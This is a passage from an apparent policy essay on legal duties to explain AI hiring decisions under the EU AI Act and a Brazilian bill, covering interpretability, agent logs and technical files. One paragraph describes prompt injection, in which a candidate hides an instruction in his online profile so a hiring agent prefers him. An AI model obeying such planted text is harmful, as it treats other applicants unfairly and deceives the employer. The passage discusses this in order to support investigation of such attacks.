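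The authority also has an advantage over the deployer, because the provider has to demonstrate that its system complies. An inspector who doubts a claim about bias can tell the provider that its evidence is insufficient and let its engineers decide how to strengthen that evidence, without having to produce a mechanistic finding herself.

The practical solution for employers is a contract, signed before they start using the software, in which the provider could agree to analyse a disputed decision on request, explain the result and its limits in plain language, and keep each version of the model for as long as applicants can bring claims. The provider wouldn't have to store activations, since it could largely reproduce them by running the same CV through the same version. Article 26 requires the employer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short if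 an applicant learns about the software a year later.

### Whether better methods raise the duty

Several of these provisions depend on the "state of the art", so progress in interpretability could change what firms must do without any amendment. The phrase means different things in different texts.

| Text | Meaning of "state of the art" | Would a method that only a few laboratories use count? |
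|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | "Generally acknowledged" state of the art, without a definition | Probably not, until most experts accept it |
| Brazilian bill, Article 4 | Reasonable and available technical means, based on evidence and consolidated good practices | Probably not |

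The Brazilian clause matters most because it qualifies the right to an explanation itself. A consumer lawyer could argue that the duty rises with the research:

1. Firms must implement the right to an explanation considering the state of the art.
2. The state of the art includes any technical means that is reasonable, available and consistent with consolidated good practice.
3. Interpretability methods are becoming means of this kind.
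4. Firms must use such means if the explanation would otherwise be insufficient.
5. Progress in interpretability therefore raises what firms owe.

The clause and its definition support the first two steps. The third step is a forecast, and it is more plausible for probes and simple edits than for complete circuits. The fourth is disputable because "considering" the state of the art is weaker than "using" it. But firms must always take effective measures, and it would be hard to call a measure effective if a better one was affordable and widely used. The conclusion follows if interpretability matures, though only after some delay, because good practices take time to consolidate.

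A firm could use the same clause as an excuse:

1. Firms must implement the right to an explanation considering the state of the art.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give a complete account of why a large neural network produced a particular score.
3. The law can't require firms to do what available means don't allow.
4. Firms therefore don't have to explain the score.

The firm could add that senators presumably wanted the clause to have some effect, since they extended it to rights it did not qualify in the original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023). Firms also need to know what to prepare for. The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), asks for clear regulation that promotes innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights, and a duty that changed with every new research result would hardly be clear.

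The last step of the excuse fails because a firm that can't give a complete account may still be able to give a useful partial one. It can say which data the system used, what change would have led to a different score, and whether the score changes with the applicant's name. Economists have used matched CVs to study discrimination by human employers since at least 2003, so a firm could hardly call that technique immature. The bill requires "sufficient" information, and someone can contest a score without a full description of the network.

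The edit for race and sex has worked on four models in one study. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly on prompts with different wording. A Brazilian court would probably not treat the edit as a consolidated good practice in 2026, but it might in a few years if other teams confirm the result.

The better reading is therefore that the state of the art affects how a firm finds out why its system produced a score, and how much detail it must give. Because interpretability is immature, a firm need not supply a circuit diagram, but it must still give some explanation, especially if it chose a network it couldn't explain when a simpler model would have been adequate.

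### Agents that act over many steps

The examples so far have involved one input and one output, but AI agents receive a goal, divide it into tasks, use tools such as web browsers and email, and adjust their plans to what they find. An employer might ask an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might read 300 applications, look up candidates online, write to their referees and book interviews.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of research on such systems, point out that explanation methods like SHAP account for a single prediction. With an agent, people also need to know why it took a particular sequence of actions. The survey expects legal compliance to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning. (A tool call is an instruction from the agent to another program, such as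 a search engine.)

Records of what the agent did could matter more than explanations of its internal mechanisms. Suppose the agent drops an applicant after finding a news story about the fraud conviction of someone else with the same name. The log would show the search, the page and when the agent removed her from the list, so she could correct the mistake at once. A perfect account of how the model processed the page might only confirm that the model processed the story correctly and treated it as a reason for rejection.

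Records also help people investigate attacks. An agent can mistake text on a web page for an instruction, so a rival candidate could hide a sentence in his online profile telling the agent to prefer him. In one benchmark cited by Syed and colleagues, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4, which is now an old model. If the employer has kept a copy of what the agent read, an investigator can find the hidden sentence.

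But the hiring study shows that records can fail to reveal bias. For each of the two candidates with the same CV, the log would contain the CV, the model's respectable reasons, the decision and perhaps a recruiter's approval. Neither log would look wrong on its own. Somebody would find the bias only by comparing the two logs, rerunning the case with another name, or examining the model. An approval is also weak evidence that a person considered the case, because people who confirm hundreds of actions a day stop reading them carefully.

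So records should come first, since the other methods depend on them. To repeat the agent's decision, an engineer needs the exact page it read, the contents of its memory and the version of the model. With those, she could examine only the step at which the agent dropped the applicant, out of thousands. Syed and colleagues consider a full mechanistic understanding of an agent's behaviour over long tasks far beyond current methods, but they think narrower work is feasible in the near term, for example on the circuits that lead a model to follow harmful instructions.

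Their expectation about compliance is a forecast that no court or authority appears to have tested. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The survey found the term "agentic AI" only in an annex that the 2026 amendments added, as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products. The Act's duties are also easier to apply to a single decision than to a task with hundreds of linked ones. If the agent lowers an applicant's ranking, skips her referees and then leaves her off the interview list, a lawyer could dispute which step is the decision that Article 86 requires the employer to explain.

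Storing such records is also difficult because a full log of the agent's work would include emails from referees and web pages about hundreds of people, most of whom never applied for the job. The employer would have to limit access to the log and delete material once nobody needs it, while keeping enough to answer a claim.

### When technical detail buries an authority

A provider could comply with a request for information, and appear very open, by sending far more than the authority can use. An inspector with two weeks and no specialist training might learn nothing from a file of a thousand attribution graphs, each with tens of thousands of connections. Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider to use a language that the authority easily understands, but this means an official EU language, such as German or Portuguese, and doesn't oblige the provider to write clearly.

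Authorities are short of specialists as well. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for a 100-person AI safety unit in the AI Office. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. National authorities that supervise hiring or credit software may well have fewer experts. Orgad and colleagues note that policymakers rely on summaries of how fair or compliant a whole system is, while developers need details of its mechanisms.

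Leaving mechanistic findings out of technical files would deprive authorities of evidence that written reasoning and ordinary tests may not provide. It would be better to include them and make the provider responsible for interpreting them, as Günther and colleagues do with their explanation cards. A provider could put a similar page at the front of each finding in its technical file, listing the claim, the test, the cases where the test failed and the conclusions that the finding doesn't support.

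For the edit to Gemma-3 12B, the page could read as follows:

> We changed how the model represents race and sex. In our tests with realistic prompts, the difference in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points. The model also became less strict and did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. We did not test age, disability or pregnancy. These results do not show that the model treats every applicant fairly.

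The provider would write this summary, so it could still leave out inconvenient results. The authority therefore also needs the full material, in a form that lets an expert repeat the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* suggests checks that a non-specialist inspector could request. The provider should test a random sample of cases instead of its best ones, report the failures, and run the same method on a scrambled model to see whether it produces apparent findings there too.

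The inspector can also check the most important claim herself. She can send the software a few hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, along with the employer's prompt, and count the interviews. She doesn't need to know how the engineers found the direction for race or why they chose the midpoint.
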